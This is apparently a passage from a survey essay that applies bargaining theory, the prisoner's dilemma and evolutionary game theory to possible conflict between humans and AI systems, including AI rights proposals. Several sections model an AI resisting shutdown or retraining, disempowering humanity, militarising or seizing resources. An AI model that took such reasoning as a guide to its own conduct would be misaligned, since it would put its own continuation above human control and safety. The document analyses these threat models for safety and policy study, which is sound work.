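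Fearon's model can also explain why wars happen. One cause is disagreement about who would win. Suppose the stronger side puts its chance of victory at 90%, but its opponent puts that chance at 60%. The stronger side then demands at least 80 and the weaker side at least 30, for a total of 110 when only 100 is available. With 100 at stake, no split will satisfy both sides if the gap between their estimates, in percentage points, is greater than the total cost of the war.

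Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that people and AIs would be especially prone to disagree about their odds of winning a war. An AI's test scores don't translate into such odds, and there has been no earlier war between humans and AIs to learn from. Both sides would have reason to bluff, and leaders who regard AIs as mere tools may not think of bargaining with them. Goldstein recognises that both sides might find the odds equally hard to judge and so reach similar estimates, but he replies that they may analyse the same evidence in very different ways. That is less certain for AIs that learned much of what they know from human writing, and Goldstein himself recommends building AIs that reason about evidence as people do.

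### When a promise won't last

Two sides can agree about the odds and still fight if those odds are about to change. Suppose they have 100 to divide this year and another 100 next year, and they care equally about both years. A war this year would decide who gets the whole 200, and each side loses 10 in any war. The rising side would have a 30% chance of winning a war this year and a 95% chance next year.

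The declining side has a 70% chance of winning today, so war now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to it. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the full 100 this year. Next year the rising side could get 95 − 10 = 85 by fighting, so it will leave the declining side no more than 15. Peace is therefore worth at most 115 to the declining side, which is less than 130, so it attacks.

Both sides would have preferred a deal to war. If the rising side gave up 135 over the two years, it would keep 65, which is more than the 50 it can expect from war now. But it would have to leave its opponent at least 35 next year, when it could do better by fighting. Even if it makes the promise sincerely today, it would gain by breaking it next year. Because the declining side can't rely on the promise, it may attack even if it isn't greedy, like Hobbes's farmer.

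If the rising side's chance of winning went up only to 60%, it could expect 50 from fighting next year and would leave its opponent up to 50. The declining side could then get up to 150 from peace, more than the 130 it expects from war. In this example, the two sides can find a deal that neither will later want to break if the rising side's chance stays below 80%.

Goldstein expects AI to cause the more dangerous kind of shift in power, because more data and computing power have steadily improved AI systems, some abilities have appeared suddenly as systems grew, and AIs may increasingly help to build their successors. Fearon later argued that rational opponents can often bargain their way through a gradual shift, so sudden shifts should worry us most.

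Some compromises would change the balance of power. If an AI let people install an off switch, it would be less able to hold them to their side of the bargain. If people let it improve itself a little, they would strengthen a possible enemy. Goldstein compares these cases with the Golan Heights, whose high ground gives a military advantage to whoever holds it. He suggests limiting how quickly AI capabilities grow. In the example above, keeping the rising side's chance below 80% would be enough, but someone would have to enforce the limit against developers or AIs with reasons to evade it.

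### Boundaries that both sides can see

Even enemies often limit what they do to each other. Goldstein models the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained too. Each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one shows restraint, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Mutual restraint and total war are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do.

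The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people settle their expectations of one another with focal points, options that stand out to everyone without discussion. An army may stop at a river or coastline because both sides can tell when someone has crossed it. The idea also applies to property. A fence protects a field partly because it shows everyone where the field ends.

Goldstein worries that humans and AIs may lack common focal points. A country may spare its enemy's cities so that the enemy will spare its own, but AIs may have neither cities nor civilians, and their data centres may be in the middle of our cities. He suggests giving AIs a territory, perhaps Antarctica. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's proposal to publish a list of the retaliation that each attack would bring, which might match each human city with a group of computers.

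These proposals could give both sides boundaries to respect, but focal points don't have to be fair. A border that leaves one side with nine-tenths of the land can be as clear as one that divides it equally. Agents who all want secure boundaries can therefore settle on very different systems of property.

### Contracts between people and AIs

Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* gives the most detailed argument that particular liberal institutions could keep the peace between people and AIs. Salib and Goldstein start from present law, under which an AI is its owner's property. A company has good reason to shut down or retrain an AI whose goals differ from the company's. A sufficiently capable AI has reason to resist, and because governments would side with the company, the AI has reason to disempower people in general.

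They treat humans and AIs as two players, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack is an attempt to disempower the other side permanently. The payoffs are illustrative:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and AIs face the same dilemma as the traders, but the payoffs are a thousand times larger and the loser can't retaliate later. Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does. Threatening AIs with legal penalties wouldn't deter them, because they already expect people to shut them down.

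In Salib and Goldstein's model, giving AIs a right not to be deleted replaces the human attack with exploitation, where people make AIs work for them but treat them somewhat better. If the AI submits, it gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get by resisting, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving AIs alone.

That peace is fragile. Humans need more than 3,000 and AIs more than 1,000, so the total they share must exceed 4,000. If a lone attacker could gain only 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of the right would satisfy both. The AIs may also doubt that people will keep honouring a right that requires them to give up so much. And if people became kinder and stopped exploiting AIs, the AIs would do best to attack them.

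Salib and Goldstein think contracts would work better because trade leaves both sides richer. They return to the small game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In their version, if courts enforce the deal, a side that cheats alone no longer gets 5. Both sides get 2 instead, so each prefers to do its part and get 3. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. It would also need the right to own what it earned and to sue anyone who harmed it. Otherwise, people could seize its earnings or force it to accept bad terms.

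No court could enforce a contract not to go to war, because the winner could abolish the court. Salib and Goldstein rely instead on the value of continued trade. A successful attack is worth 5,000 and each trade is worth 3, so 1,667 trades are worth slightly more than an attack. Each side then does better to keep trading, provided it expects the other to do the same.

Salib and Goldstein leave out any preference for earlier payoffs and say that including one would generally just require more trades. That is true only for very patient agents. If each trade counts for w times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − w), which exceeds 5,000 only if w is above 0.9994. At 0.999, even infinitely many trades are worth only 3,000. With one trade a day, the condition allows almost a one-in-five chance each year that trade will break down. With one a month, it allows less than a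 1% chance. Salib and Goldstein imagine billions of contracts, which would make the condition much easier to meet, but nobody knows whether 3 and 5,000 are anywhere near the right proportions.

Only future trades count towards the total, because an AI that attacked would normally keep whatever it had already earned. A long history of profitable trade therefore gives it no reason not to attack unless it expects the trade to continue.

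As Salib and Goldstein point out, the new game is a stag hunt, so mutual attack remains stable. How much trust peace requires depends on the value of trade. Let V be what each side gets from lasting trade, and q the chance that the other side will choose it. Trading is then worth qV on average, while attacking is worth 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q). Trading is better if

q > 1,000/(V − 4,000).

If V is 5,001, each side has to be more than 99.9% sure that the other will keep the peace. If V is 6,000, it has to be more than 50% sure, and if V is 14,000, more than 10%. Trade that is only slightly better than war is a poor basis for peace. This is one reason why Salib and Goldstein would grant AIs rights before they are dangerous. People would show that they meant to cooperate by giving up profits they could have taken by force.

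Treating humanity as a single player also ignores people's different incentives. A company that shuts down an AI gets the benefit, but everyone shares the risk of retaliation. Salib and Goldstein rely on the law to coordinate people, which requires courts willing to enforce an AI's contract against its developer.

Their proposal would give AIs only some liberal rights. They would deny AIs comprehensive privacy and the rights to improve themselves and to reproduce without oversight, because hidden or rapidly growing abilities make war more likely. They make no strong recommendation about voting rights. If they are right, safety is a reason to give AIs secure property, but also to supervise them in ways that few liberals would accept for people.

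### When one side needs nothing from the other

All of this assumes that people will still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein defend this assumption with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. They imagine a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 to do it, because half an hour of her own time is worth $500. An AI that was better than people at every task might likewise pay them to maintain its servers, freeing more of its computer chips for work it valued more.

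The principle fails if people use up whatever the AI is short of. People can live without advanced chips, but not without energy. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI that needed more energy would do best to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

Comparative advantage shows that trade is better than no trade, but not that it is better than theft. Suppose a person's work is worth 10 a year to an AI, which pays 4 for it and so gains 6. If the land and electricity that keep the person alive would be worth 50 a year to the AI, taking them would leave it 44 a year better off, even after it lost the 6 from trade. Only the losses and risks involved in the theft would stop it. People who could not impose any would be as unprotected as Hume's creatures.

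Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful to ignore the losses it would suffer in a war. It would need to win quickly, with few losses and little risk of defeat, before people could destroy the resources it wanted. They suggest keeping the potential losses high, for example with an emergency system that could cripple the production of advanced chips.

In Fearon's model, an AI with a 99% chance of winning a war that would cost it 0.5 would demand at least 98.5 out of 100. If people could raise that cost to 20, it would settle for as little as 79. But this peace depends on people's ability to do damage. They would keep their share even if they had nothing to sell, but would lose it if the AI found a way to disable the system.

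Granting rights could also make an AI independent of people sooner, since it could spend its earnings on research or weapons. Salib and Goldstein still think rights would probably reduce the danger, because they expect a moderately powerful AI without rights to attack anyway, so at worst the rights would only delay the war. They accept that the delay could make the war more destructive, and they would forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence. Their argument about delay is convincing only if the situation without rights is a prisoner's dilemma, and they acknowledge that a stag hunt might also describe it. In that case, peace would be possible without rights, and enriching a potential enemy would be harder to defend.

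They also cite evidence that trade discourages violence among people. In India, cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading have less religious conflict. In a randomised trial by Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the idea that trade can give people a stake in each other's safety. But they come from groups of people with broadly similar abilities, so we can't infer from them what happens when one side has no further use for the other.

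### An AI that fears its successors

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2018) looks for a reason an AI might respect property even if it could learn to seize it. He uses what the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein call a jungle, an economy in which the stronger take from the weaker. In this model, an AI that is stronger than every human and can always use more resources takes everything.

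Gans then supposes that building strength uses up resources. The AI keeps building as long as each increase brings in more resources than it uses and the AI already holds enough to make it. For example, the AI would use 6 units of resources to take another 10 if it already had the 6. If both conditions hold at every step, an AI that only wants paperclips ends up owning all the world's resources.

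He avoids this result by assuming that an AI can improve only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power. A paperclip maximiser that wanted to conquer the world would therefore have to create a more powerful AI with a different goal. That AI could take its maker's resources along with everyone else's. The paperclip maximiser would then end up with no paperclips, whereas it could make at least a few without the specialist, so it leaves the specialist switched off. It may still create AIs that do research, since it can withhold resources from them.

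The maker could try to avoid this by giving the specialist the goal of handing over whatever it seizes. Gans replies that the specialist could never be sure its job was finished and couldn't undo its own shutdown, so it would keep gathering power just in case. But the maker might instead build a stronger copy of itself whose only goal was also to make paperclips, or improve itself without changing its goal. Gans grants that an AI able to improve itself this way would again be dangerous, and he leaves it to AI researchers to say whether one could. His argument is therefore reassuring only if AIs find it about as hard as we do to control what they create.

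Gans concludes that an AI that restrained itself in this way would get resources only through voluntary trade, so it could not make people worse off, and that property rules might enforce themselves. Both claims go too far. An AI that bought farmland from willing sellers could still raise the price of food for everyone else. Nobody enforces property rights in the jungle, so an AI without power would be at the mercy of any human who wanted its property, and the weakest humans at the mercy of the strongest. Gans gives one AI a reason not to become a conqueror, but doesn't explain what protects the other owners.

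### Arming without fighting

Turchin and Denkenberger reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*. They argue that a capable AI will tend to militarise, that is, to acquire ways to kill an opponent or change the opponent's will without negotiating. If its goals cover the whole Earth or have no limit, they will conflict with the goals of states, other AIs and perhaps its makers. Even a benevolent AI would need to be able to protect people everywhere from rival AIs. Turchin and Denkenberger compare such an AI to the Soviet Union, which set out to improve workers' lives and built an enormous nuclear arsenal.

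They doubt that the first such AI would necessarily be far ahead of its rivals. If a thousand teams succeeded at random times over a year, the second would typically follow the first by about eight hours. They admit, though, that most existing teams are not trying to build a general AI.

Arming can be rational even for agents who never fight. Suppose two equal rivals divide 100 without fighting, in proportion to their chances of winning a war, so each gets 50. If one spends 10 on weapons and raises its chance to 70%, it gets 70 − 10 = 60 and its rival gets 30. If both spend 10, their chances are equal again and each is left with 40. Each does better by arming, whatever the other does, but both end up poorer than if neither had armed. Weapons may therefore be a convergent goal while war is not.

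This is another prisoner's dilemma, so the two might escape it by dealing with each other repeatedly. If each would retaliate permanently against a violation, an agreement not to arm can last as long as each gives the future a weight of at least (60 − 50)/(60 − 40) = 0.5. But each would also have to be able to see whether the other was arming, which is harder if the weapons are software.

Turchin and Denkenberger claim that an AI with unlimited goals must try to take over the world. But even an agent that wants everything has reason to accept a share if it would probably lose a war. Large ambitions do make peace more fragile if they raise the value of the prize but not the cost of war. Suppose the stronger side has a 70% chance of winning, and war would cost each side 10. If the prize is worth 10,000, any split giving the stronger side between 6,990 and 7,010 is better for both sides than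 war, but a disagreement of more than 0.2 percentage points about the odds is enough to rule out a deal. If the prize is worth only 100, it takes a disagreement of more than 20 points. This difference disappears if the cost of war rises in proportion to the prize.

### Designing the social contract

In his 2009 talk, Omohundro treats the terms of peace as something people can design. He lists three sources of cooperation: gains agents can make only together, losses they can avoid together, and compassion. Since he expects some future agents to lack compassion, he looks for contracts that the participants themselves can enforce.

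Several of his proposals address problems in the models above. Agents that could reveal their source code and goals could more easily agree about the odds of war and prove that they meant to keep a promise. Mathematically proven limits on what an agent can do would reassure others that it couldn't later break the deal. He would have agents monitor one another, watch the monitors, and punish anyone who fails to punish a violation. He would also limit how powerful any one agent can become, because a contract that relies on group enforcement fails once one member can defeat the rest.

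That last proposal resembles the liberal idea of limited power, but its purpose is to keep the contract enforceable. Enforcement can support bad rules just as well. Omohundro notes that some social contracts go against the preferences of every member. Suppose a rule makes everyone give up 1 a year for no purpose, and the others impose a loss of 5 on anyone who refuses or won't join in the punishment. If punishing someone means losing less than 5, each member will obey the rule and enforce it, although all would be better off without it. The same threat of punishment could sustain a caste system.

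Omohundro accordingly says in his slides that we must choose the rights we want. He cites changes in human morality, such as those on slavery, torture and women's rights. He also thinks people will need AIs to help design these contracts, which means trusting those AIs before the safeguards exist. To make that trust possible, he proposes starting with hardware and software that engineers can prove to be limited.

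## Evolutionary arguments and simulations

Unlike a social contract, a way of behaving can spread without anyone designing it. If honest agents last longer than dishonest ones, or if others copy them more often, honesty will become common even among agents that don't know why it helps them. Researchers use evolutionary models to work out which kinds of behaviour survive long competition, which is a separate question from whether the surviving agents value anything.

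### Axelrod's tournaments

The best-known evidence comes from two computer tournaments of around 1980. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod describes inviting experts to write programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. As with the two traders who meet every week, each player scored 3 if both were honest and 1 if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheater scored 5 and the other 0. Axelrod received fourteen entries from economists, psychologists, sociologists, political scientists and mathematicians, and added a program that chose at random. According to Tesfatsion's *Notes on Axelrod's Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments* (2003), each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself. Axelrod ran the tournament five times to reduce the effect of luck.

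The winner was the simplest entry, tit for tat. It is honest in the first round and afterwards does whatever its partner did in the previous round. Axelrod then held a second tournament, which drew sixty-two entries from six countries. The entrants all knew the results of the first, but tit for tat won again.

Axelrod found that successful programs didn't cheat first, retaliated when a partner cheated, cooperated again afterwards, and behaved clearly enough for a partner to adapt to them. Contrary to his expectation, retaliating quickly worked better than waiting, because a partner that gets away with cheating learns that cheating works.

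Tit for tat can't outscore its partner in any match, but it can still get the highest total score. Suppose ten players each play 200 rounds against each of the others, and that two of them use tit for tat while eight always cheat. The two tit-for-tat players get 600 each from their match. Against a cheat, tit for tat loses the first round and then cheats too, so it gets 199 and the cheat gets 204. Two cheats get 200 each. In total, each tit-for-tat player gets 2,192 and each cheat gets 1,808. A single tit-for-tat player among nine cheats would get 1,791, slightly less than the 1,804 each cheat would get. This fits Axelrod's finding that cooperation can spread from a small cluster but not from one individual.

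Axelrod also ran what Tesfatsion calls an ecological tournament, in which the programs from the second tournament multiplied according to their scores. Programs that exploited naive opponents did well at first but declined once those opponents had died out.

The programs had no desires or understanding, and Axelrod stresses that cooperation of this kind needs no rationality, trust, altruism or central authority. His main historical example is the Western Front in the First World War, where soldiers often held their fire as long as the other side did. One soldier observed in 1915 that his side could easily shell the ration wagons crowding the road behind the enemy's trenches, but that the enemy would then do the same to them. In one sector, both sides treated eight to nine in the morning as private time. The soldiers disobeyed their commanders to keep these arrangements, which lasted because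 the same small units faced each other for long periods. The two sides remained enemies, and the war went on around them. Selection for reciprocity can therefore produce peaceful conduct between two parties without making either value peace.

Tit for tat also copes badly with mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players cheats by accident, they take turns retaliating, and each averages 2.5 a round instead of 3. A second accident can leave them both cheating every round. A more generous version sometimes forgives cheating, but the chance of forgiveness must be below one in three to deter it. This is because a partner who cheats once gains 2, then loses 3 if the generous player retaliates. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes generous tit for tat as the champion after the original. The next champion was "win-stay, lose-shift",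 which repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one.

Axelrod thought that once reciprocity was established, not even a cluster of exploiters could overcome it. This is true as long as nearly everyone retaliates. But when everyone cooperates, agents that never retaliate do as well as those that would, so agents that never retaliate can become common by chance. Exploiters can then take advantage of them, so a long period of cooperation may leave a population more vulnerable.

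### Extortion and generosity

Press and Dyson (2012) proved in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that one player in this game can force an unequal division on the other, which game theorists had generally assumed was impossible. They discovered "zero-determinant" strategies, some of which amount to extortion, that let one player fix a linear relationship between the two players' average scores, whatever the other player does.

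One extortioner of this kind chooses honesty with a probability that depends on the previous round:

- 11/13 if both players were honest
- 1/2 if only the partner cheated
- 7/26 if only the extortioner cheated
- 0 if both cheated

Two players who always cheat each average 1 point a round. Over many rounds, the extortioner's gain above that is always three times the partner's. If the partner is honest in every round, the extortioner averages 3.73 and the partner 1.91, which is the most the partner can get. Cheating in return would bring both down to 1. Press and Dyson concluded that an opponent who merely adjusts his behaviour to raise his own score does best to give in. Repeated dealing can therefore sustain extortion as well as fair exchange, even between players who start with equal power.

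Extortion works less well in a population, because extortioners also meet each other. When two play, each insists on gaining three times as much as the other, so neither gains anything. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied populations in which individuals copy the strategies of more successful neighbours. In their game, a player who acts honestly loses 1 and gives the partner 3, so each player gains 2 if both are honest and 0 if both cheat.

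They found that evolution favours a group of strategies they call generous. A generous player settles for mutual honesty with any partner who will accept it. If the partner departs from it, both players lose, but the generous player loses more:

partner's loss = χ × generous player's loss, where χ is between 0 and 1.

In a population of N individuals, no other strategy has a selective advantage over a generous one of this type if

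χ ≥ (N + 1)/(2N − 1).

For a population of 100, χ must be at least about 0.51, which means the partner must lose at least 51 for every 100 that the generous player loses. Stewart and Plotkin therefore describe the most successful strategies as not too generous.

A player who never outscores an opponent can still have a higher average score than an exploiter. Suppose two generous players get 2 each when they meet, but a generous player gets only 1 against an exploiter, who gets 1.4. In a population of 100 with one exploiter, each generous player has 98 matches worth 2 and one worth 1, for an average of 1.99. The exploiter averages only 1.4, so others have no reason to copy it. In a population of two, the generous player gets 1 and the exploiter 1.4, so exploitation spreads. In the simulations, extortioners were also common in very small populations and rare in larger ones.

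When Stewart and Plotkin started populations of 100 with extortionate strategies, selection moved them towards generosity. They also ran simulations that allowed every strategy that depends only on the previous round. Except when populations were very small, they spent more than 100 times as long near the resistant generous strategies as chance would predict. This is strong evidence that selection favours generosity, but it doesn't show that generosity is nearly universal. If those strategies made up one part in 10,000 of the possible strategies, a population that spent 100 times as long near them as chance would predict would still be there only 1% of the time. According to *Physics Breakthrough Disproves Fundamental Assumptions of the Chicago School* (2023), Stewart and Plotkin also re-ran Axelrod's tournament with the new strategies. Extortioners and constant cheats won the most individual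 matches, but a generous strategy had the highest total score, ahead of tit for tat.

Generosity depends on the two players belonging to the same population. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) also finds that evolution does not end in extortion, though extortion can help cooperation get started. But the paper finds that between a host species and the smaller organisms living inside it, extortion can allow the host to enslave its guests. Extortioners then meet only members of the other species, so they avoid the stalemate that occurs when two extortioners play each other. Humans and AIs might be more like two species than one. If so, AIs could evolve to be generous to each other and extortionate towards us, or the other way round.

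Experiments with people give mixed results on whether extortion outperforms generosity. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched volunteers with either an extortionate or a generous partner. The extortioners beat every human they played, but earned less than the generous partners did. People disliked the unfairness enough to withhold cooperation, which reduced their own earnings and reduced the extortioner's even more. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, by contrast, volunteers played longer games and knew their partner was a computer. Extortion earned more than generosity, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them.

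A concern for fairness protected the volunteers in the earlier experiment, where a player who cared only about money would have given in. This suggests that valuing fairness for its own sake can help in competition because it makes a threat of refusal credible, but that the advantage may disappear when people regard the other side as a machine and see no point in punishing it.

### Competition as a source of values

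Millidge, an AI researcher, builds a broader theory on results like these. In a talk in San Diego in December 2025, he distinguished between futures in which one AI takes over and futures in which perhaps trillions of AIs compete. Many people expect this competition to remove every value that does not help its owner grow or reproduce. The writer Scott Alexander gave the classic statement of this fear in an essay that personifies such competition as the god Moloch.

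Millidge first answers that competition in nature does not have this result. Plankton live in a fairly uniform ocean and compete intensely for light and nutrients, but they have not all become one perfect species. Predators and parasites gain more from exploiting a very common species, so they evolve to do so, and it becomes less common. Energy used for one ability is also unavailable for another, which favours specialists, and every new species creates opportunities for others. But diversity is not the same as goodness, since an ocean full of different parasites would also be diverse.

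His second answer is that human values came from the same kind of competition. Like Omohundro in his example of the tribe of spear-makers, he argues that cooperative groups win if they can deal with members who take more than they give. Selection therefore favoured affection and friendship, but also anger, which motivates people to punish cheats, and envy, which makes them resist anyone who becomes too powerful. Cultures later refined these feelings into ideas such as duty, honour and justice, which parents and teachers could pass on.

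He treats liberalism as a further step in this process. He calls it a social technology because it lets people with different beliefs set aside their differences and work together, and he partly credits it with the success of liberal societies in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Since nothing in this account is specific to humans, he suggests that societies of AIs might invent something similar, just as unrelated animals have evolved similar eyes.

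Millidge does not expect this everywhere. He lists several conditions, and says how AIs might fail to meet them or change what they lead to:

| Condition | Why it matters | What AIs might change |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A coalition can restrain any member | One agent could outgrow all the others combined |
| Gains from trade | Cooperation leaves both sides better off | Agents that each want only one thing may have little to exchange |
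| A continuing risk of cheating | Many human values exist to prevent it | Agents that can read each other's minds may not need such values |
| Memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | AIs may remember for much longer than people |
| Communication | Agents can negotiate | AIs may be able to pass whole thoughts to each other |
| Limited computation | A rule such as "do not steal" saves working out every case | AIs might work out every case |

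Coalition politics does not require agents to have exactly equal power. Suppose the strongest of ten agents is three times as strong as each of the others. It can defeat any one of them, but any four of them together are stronger than it is. Millidge sees a big gap between being "more powerful than anybody" and being "more powerful than everybody", and he expects coalition politics to take place within it.

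Limited computation matters because agents that forecast better have less need of general rules, as with Hobbes's Foole, and Millidge regards human values as such rules. He accepts that agents able to work out every case could still form a peaceful society, since they might find that betraying a partner is never the best choice, but he doubts that they would have values in the usual sense.

His own argument also contains a reason why equal power might not last. Ancient empires stopped growing partly because their rulers had to send generals and tax collectors who might keep the land or the money for themselves. An AI could send copies of itself and stay in constant contact with them. If that removes the usual limit on size, AIs may combine into larger and larger minds until one is a singleton. Millidge calls the singleton a fixed point because nothing could restore competition afterwards.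 If the chance of a singleton forming were only 1% a century, the chance that many independent agents would remain after 300 centuries would be about 5%.

He hopes that a mind formed by voluntary mergers would have better values than one that seized power, since it would have to offer newcomers something they could accept. He imagines a kind of liberalism among minds. One reader replied that a merger could just as well combine two narrow aims. A very strong mind that wants paperclips and a weak one that wants staples might agree to form a mind that cares 99% about paperclips and 1% about staples, which would be no more humane than either of them.

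### What the critics replied

Several other readers of Millidge's talk argued that the behaviour he describes does not require the values he hopes for. One of them compared cooperation that rests on usefulness to a child's habit of asking her parents for lifts. The habit is sensible, and she follows it without thinking, but she drops it when she learns to drive. People easily revise thousands of such habits, so an AI would not need to be superintelligent to notice that a habit of honesty was no longer useful. Friendship is different because it continues even when the friend is no longer useful. Humans evolved that kind of attachment over many generations. An AI that can reason about strategy might learn to behave like a friend without it.

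This objection is convincing for agents that reason well and can easily change their habits, but less decisive for agents that others can inspect. If partners can see that an agent would abandon them once it benefited from doing so, an agent with a lasting attachment has an advantage, for the reasons Gauthier gave. Whether the objection holds for AIs then depends on how well they can detect such attachments in each other and how many of them can fake one.

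Another objection is that AIs can copy themselves. A human who grows rich still has to persuade other people to work for her, which gives her a reason to treat them well. An AI that obtains more chips can instead run more copies of itself. The critic compared this to a horde of zombies that turns everything it captures into more zombies. The copies may cooperate extremely well with each other, but that doesn't protect outsiders.

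Other readers questioned whether competition would lead back to recognisably human values. Evolution had to give our ancestors some social instincts, but one reader thought those instincts could have been as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Both legs work for walking, and two societies might likewise both curb cheating, one with courts and individual rights and the other by punishing a cheat's entire family.

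The most serious reply is that a cooperative society of AIs might leave people out. One reader pointed out that corporations have reputations, make agreements and form alliances, but nobody cares about a corporation for its own sake, and a world containing only corporations would be dead. Another noted that cooperation evolved among humans of similar power and that our treatment of other animals is not encouraging. Someone defending the talk accepted much of this, maintaining that cooperation might arise from a wide range of starting points but conceding that it need not involve humans or lead to anything we would consider good.

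These arguments all assume that AIs will compete and that selection will shape them. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, agrees with Millidge that values come from natural selection, but draws a different conclusion about present systems. Animals that could discover what was poisonous only by dying left few descendants, so animals evolved internal substitutes for selection, such as a dislike of bitter berries. Heylighen argues that language models have no such history. They don't have to keep themselves alive, and they take their goals from users, so he thinks they have no drive to survive, compete or dominate. They have still absorbed many human values from the text they learned from.

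If Heylighen is right, we can't infer a machine's motives, friendly or aggressive, from those of animals. But a system with no drive to survive could still have survival as an instrumental goal. He answers that no real machine could compute which means best serve a goal in an open-ended world. That seems too strong, since people can't compute this either and still see that money and time are useful. Selection may also begin later, if developers copy the systems that perform best and discard the others, or if systems copy themselves. Behaviour that leads to more copies will then become more common, whatever its origin.

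### Can good values compete?

Millidge hopes that competition will produce good values. In a July 2025 talk in San Francisco, Carlsmith asked whether good values that already existed could survive competition. He assumed that engineers had learned to give AIs any values they chose, so the remaining problems would come from the values themselves. He then distinguished two dangers that people often confuse.

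Some races leave everyone worse off, such as an arms race or a rush to settle distant galaxies that burns up resources. Since all the participants would prefer to stop, they can in principle agree to. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this, because better technology may make promises easier to verify.

Agreement can't solve the other problem, which arises when some values are better suited to winning. Whether such values exist depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, a term the AI researcher Paul Christiano brought into discussions of AI. Under this assumption, agents with good values can copy any rival's strategy and so suffer no built-in disadvantage. Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy beings and another wants to fill it with paperclips. Both can gather resources, build defences and make alliances in the same way. They need to act differently only at the end,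 when each uses what it has gathered.

Carlsmith's main counterexample is a power-maximising agent, which wants growth and resources for their own sake. It might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. An agent that wants to use the galaxy for something, even making paperclips, has a reason to preserve it. The two can't negotiate a slower race, because the power-maximising agent wants the race itself.

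How much this matters depends on whether the agents are competing for the same territory. If both agents expand at constant speed into separate regions of space, a power-maximising agent that is 1% faster gains only about 3% more volume. If they are heading for the same galaxies, it may reach all of them first. One reader of the talk put the chance that settlers in space could defend their claims with few resources at about 80%, and so expected power-maximising agents to destroy roughly 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith has heard others express similar confidence but is more doubtful.

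Carlsmith lists other ways the assumption could fail. An agent that refuses to lie or steal can't copy a strategy of lying and stealing. One that has to protect fragile human bodies has a weakness its rivals lack. Some agents may save effort because they don't care whether their successors share their values, or act sooner because they never stop to ask whether they are doing wrong. Some values may also be easier than others to spread by persuasion. But bad values don't necessarily win, since a cruel ruler may also have expensive tastes or rigid taboos. Carlsmith also points out that competitiveness depends on the environment, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land.

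### The effect of a small expense

A simple calculation shows how a slight disadvantage can grow. Two agents start with equal holdings, which increase by 10% each period. One reinvests everything. The other first spends 1% of its holdings on something it values, such as caring for people who can't work, and reinvests the rest. Its holdings therefore grow by a factor of 0.99 × 1.1 = 1.089 each period instead of 1.1. After t periods, its share of the total is

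0.99ᵗ/(1 + 0.99ᵗ).

That is about 27% after 100 periods and 0.7% after 500.

The spender still grows richer in absolute terms. After 100 periods it has about 5,000 times what it started with, while its rival has about 13,800 times its own starting amount. If neither can take from the other, the spender may be content. Its falling share matters if relative strength decides who wins a war, or if the two are dividing a fixed supply of land or energy. It matters less if growth stops. For example, if every resource has a secure owner after 100 periods, the spender keeps its 27% share.

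The spender can avoid this loss by postponing its spending, as the strategy-stealing assumption implies it should. If it reinvests everything for 100 periods, it will still have half of the total and can then spend about 13,800 times its original holdings on what it values. If it had instead spent 1% in every period and the rest at the end, it would have spent only about 5,600 times its original holdings in total. But it has to stop reinvesting at some point, or it will behave exactly like a power-maximising agent. Once it stops, its share falls unless it can defend what it has.

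Some values are easier to postpone than others. A paperclip maximiser loses nothing by making its paperclips later, but people who need food this year can't wait 100 periods for it. Liberal rights are particularly hard to postpone because they limit how an agent may act while it is gathering resources. A government that imprisons its critics for a century, intending to free their descendants, does not respect freedom of speech in the meantime. By the end of the century, it may also have changed so much that it no longer wants to free them.

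The calculation assumes that the 1% contributes nothing to growth, which may be wrong. If the money pays for honest courts that raise the spender's growth rate from 10% to more than about 11.1%, the spender's share will rise. Values that add more to growth than they use up will spread without requiring sacrifice. The arithmetic can't show whether liberal institutions do this.

Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require some limits on competition, at least to stop anyone creating power-maximising agents. But this also frightens him, because someone would need enough control to detect and suppress rivals everywhere, and the same control could support tyranny or centuries of stagnation. A liberal society might have to give up some of its liberalism to protect the rest. A member of his audience remarked that liberal democracies already place targeted limits on capitalist competition,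 and Carlsmith largely agreed. Stopping power-maximising agents would require much more control, however, because a single agent that escaped might eventually outgrow everyone else, whereas a competition authority can let a cartel escape for a few years.

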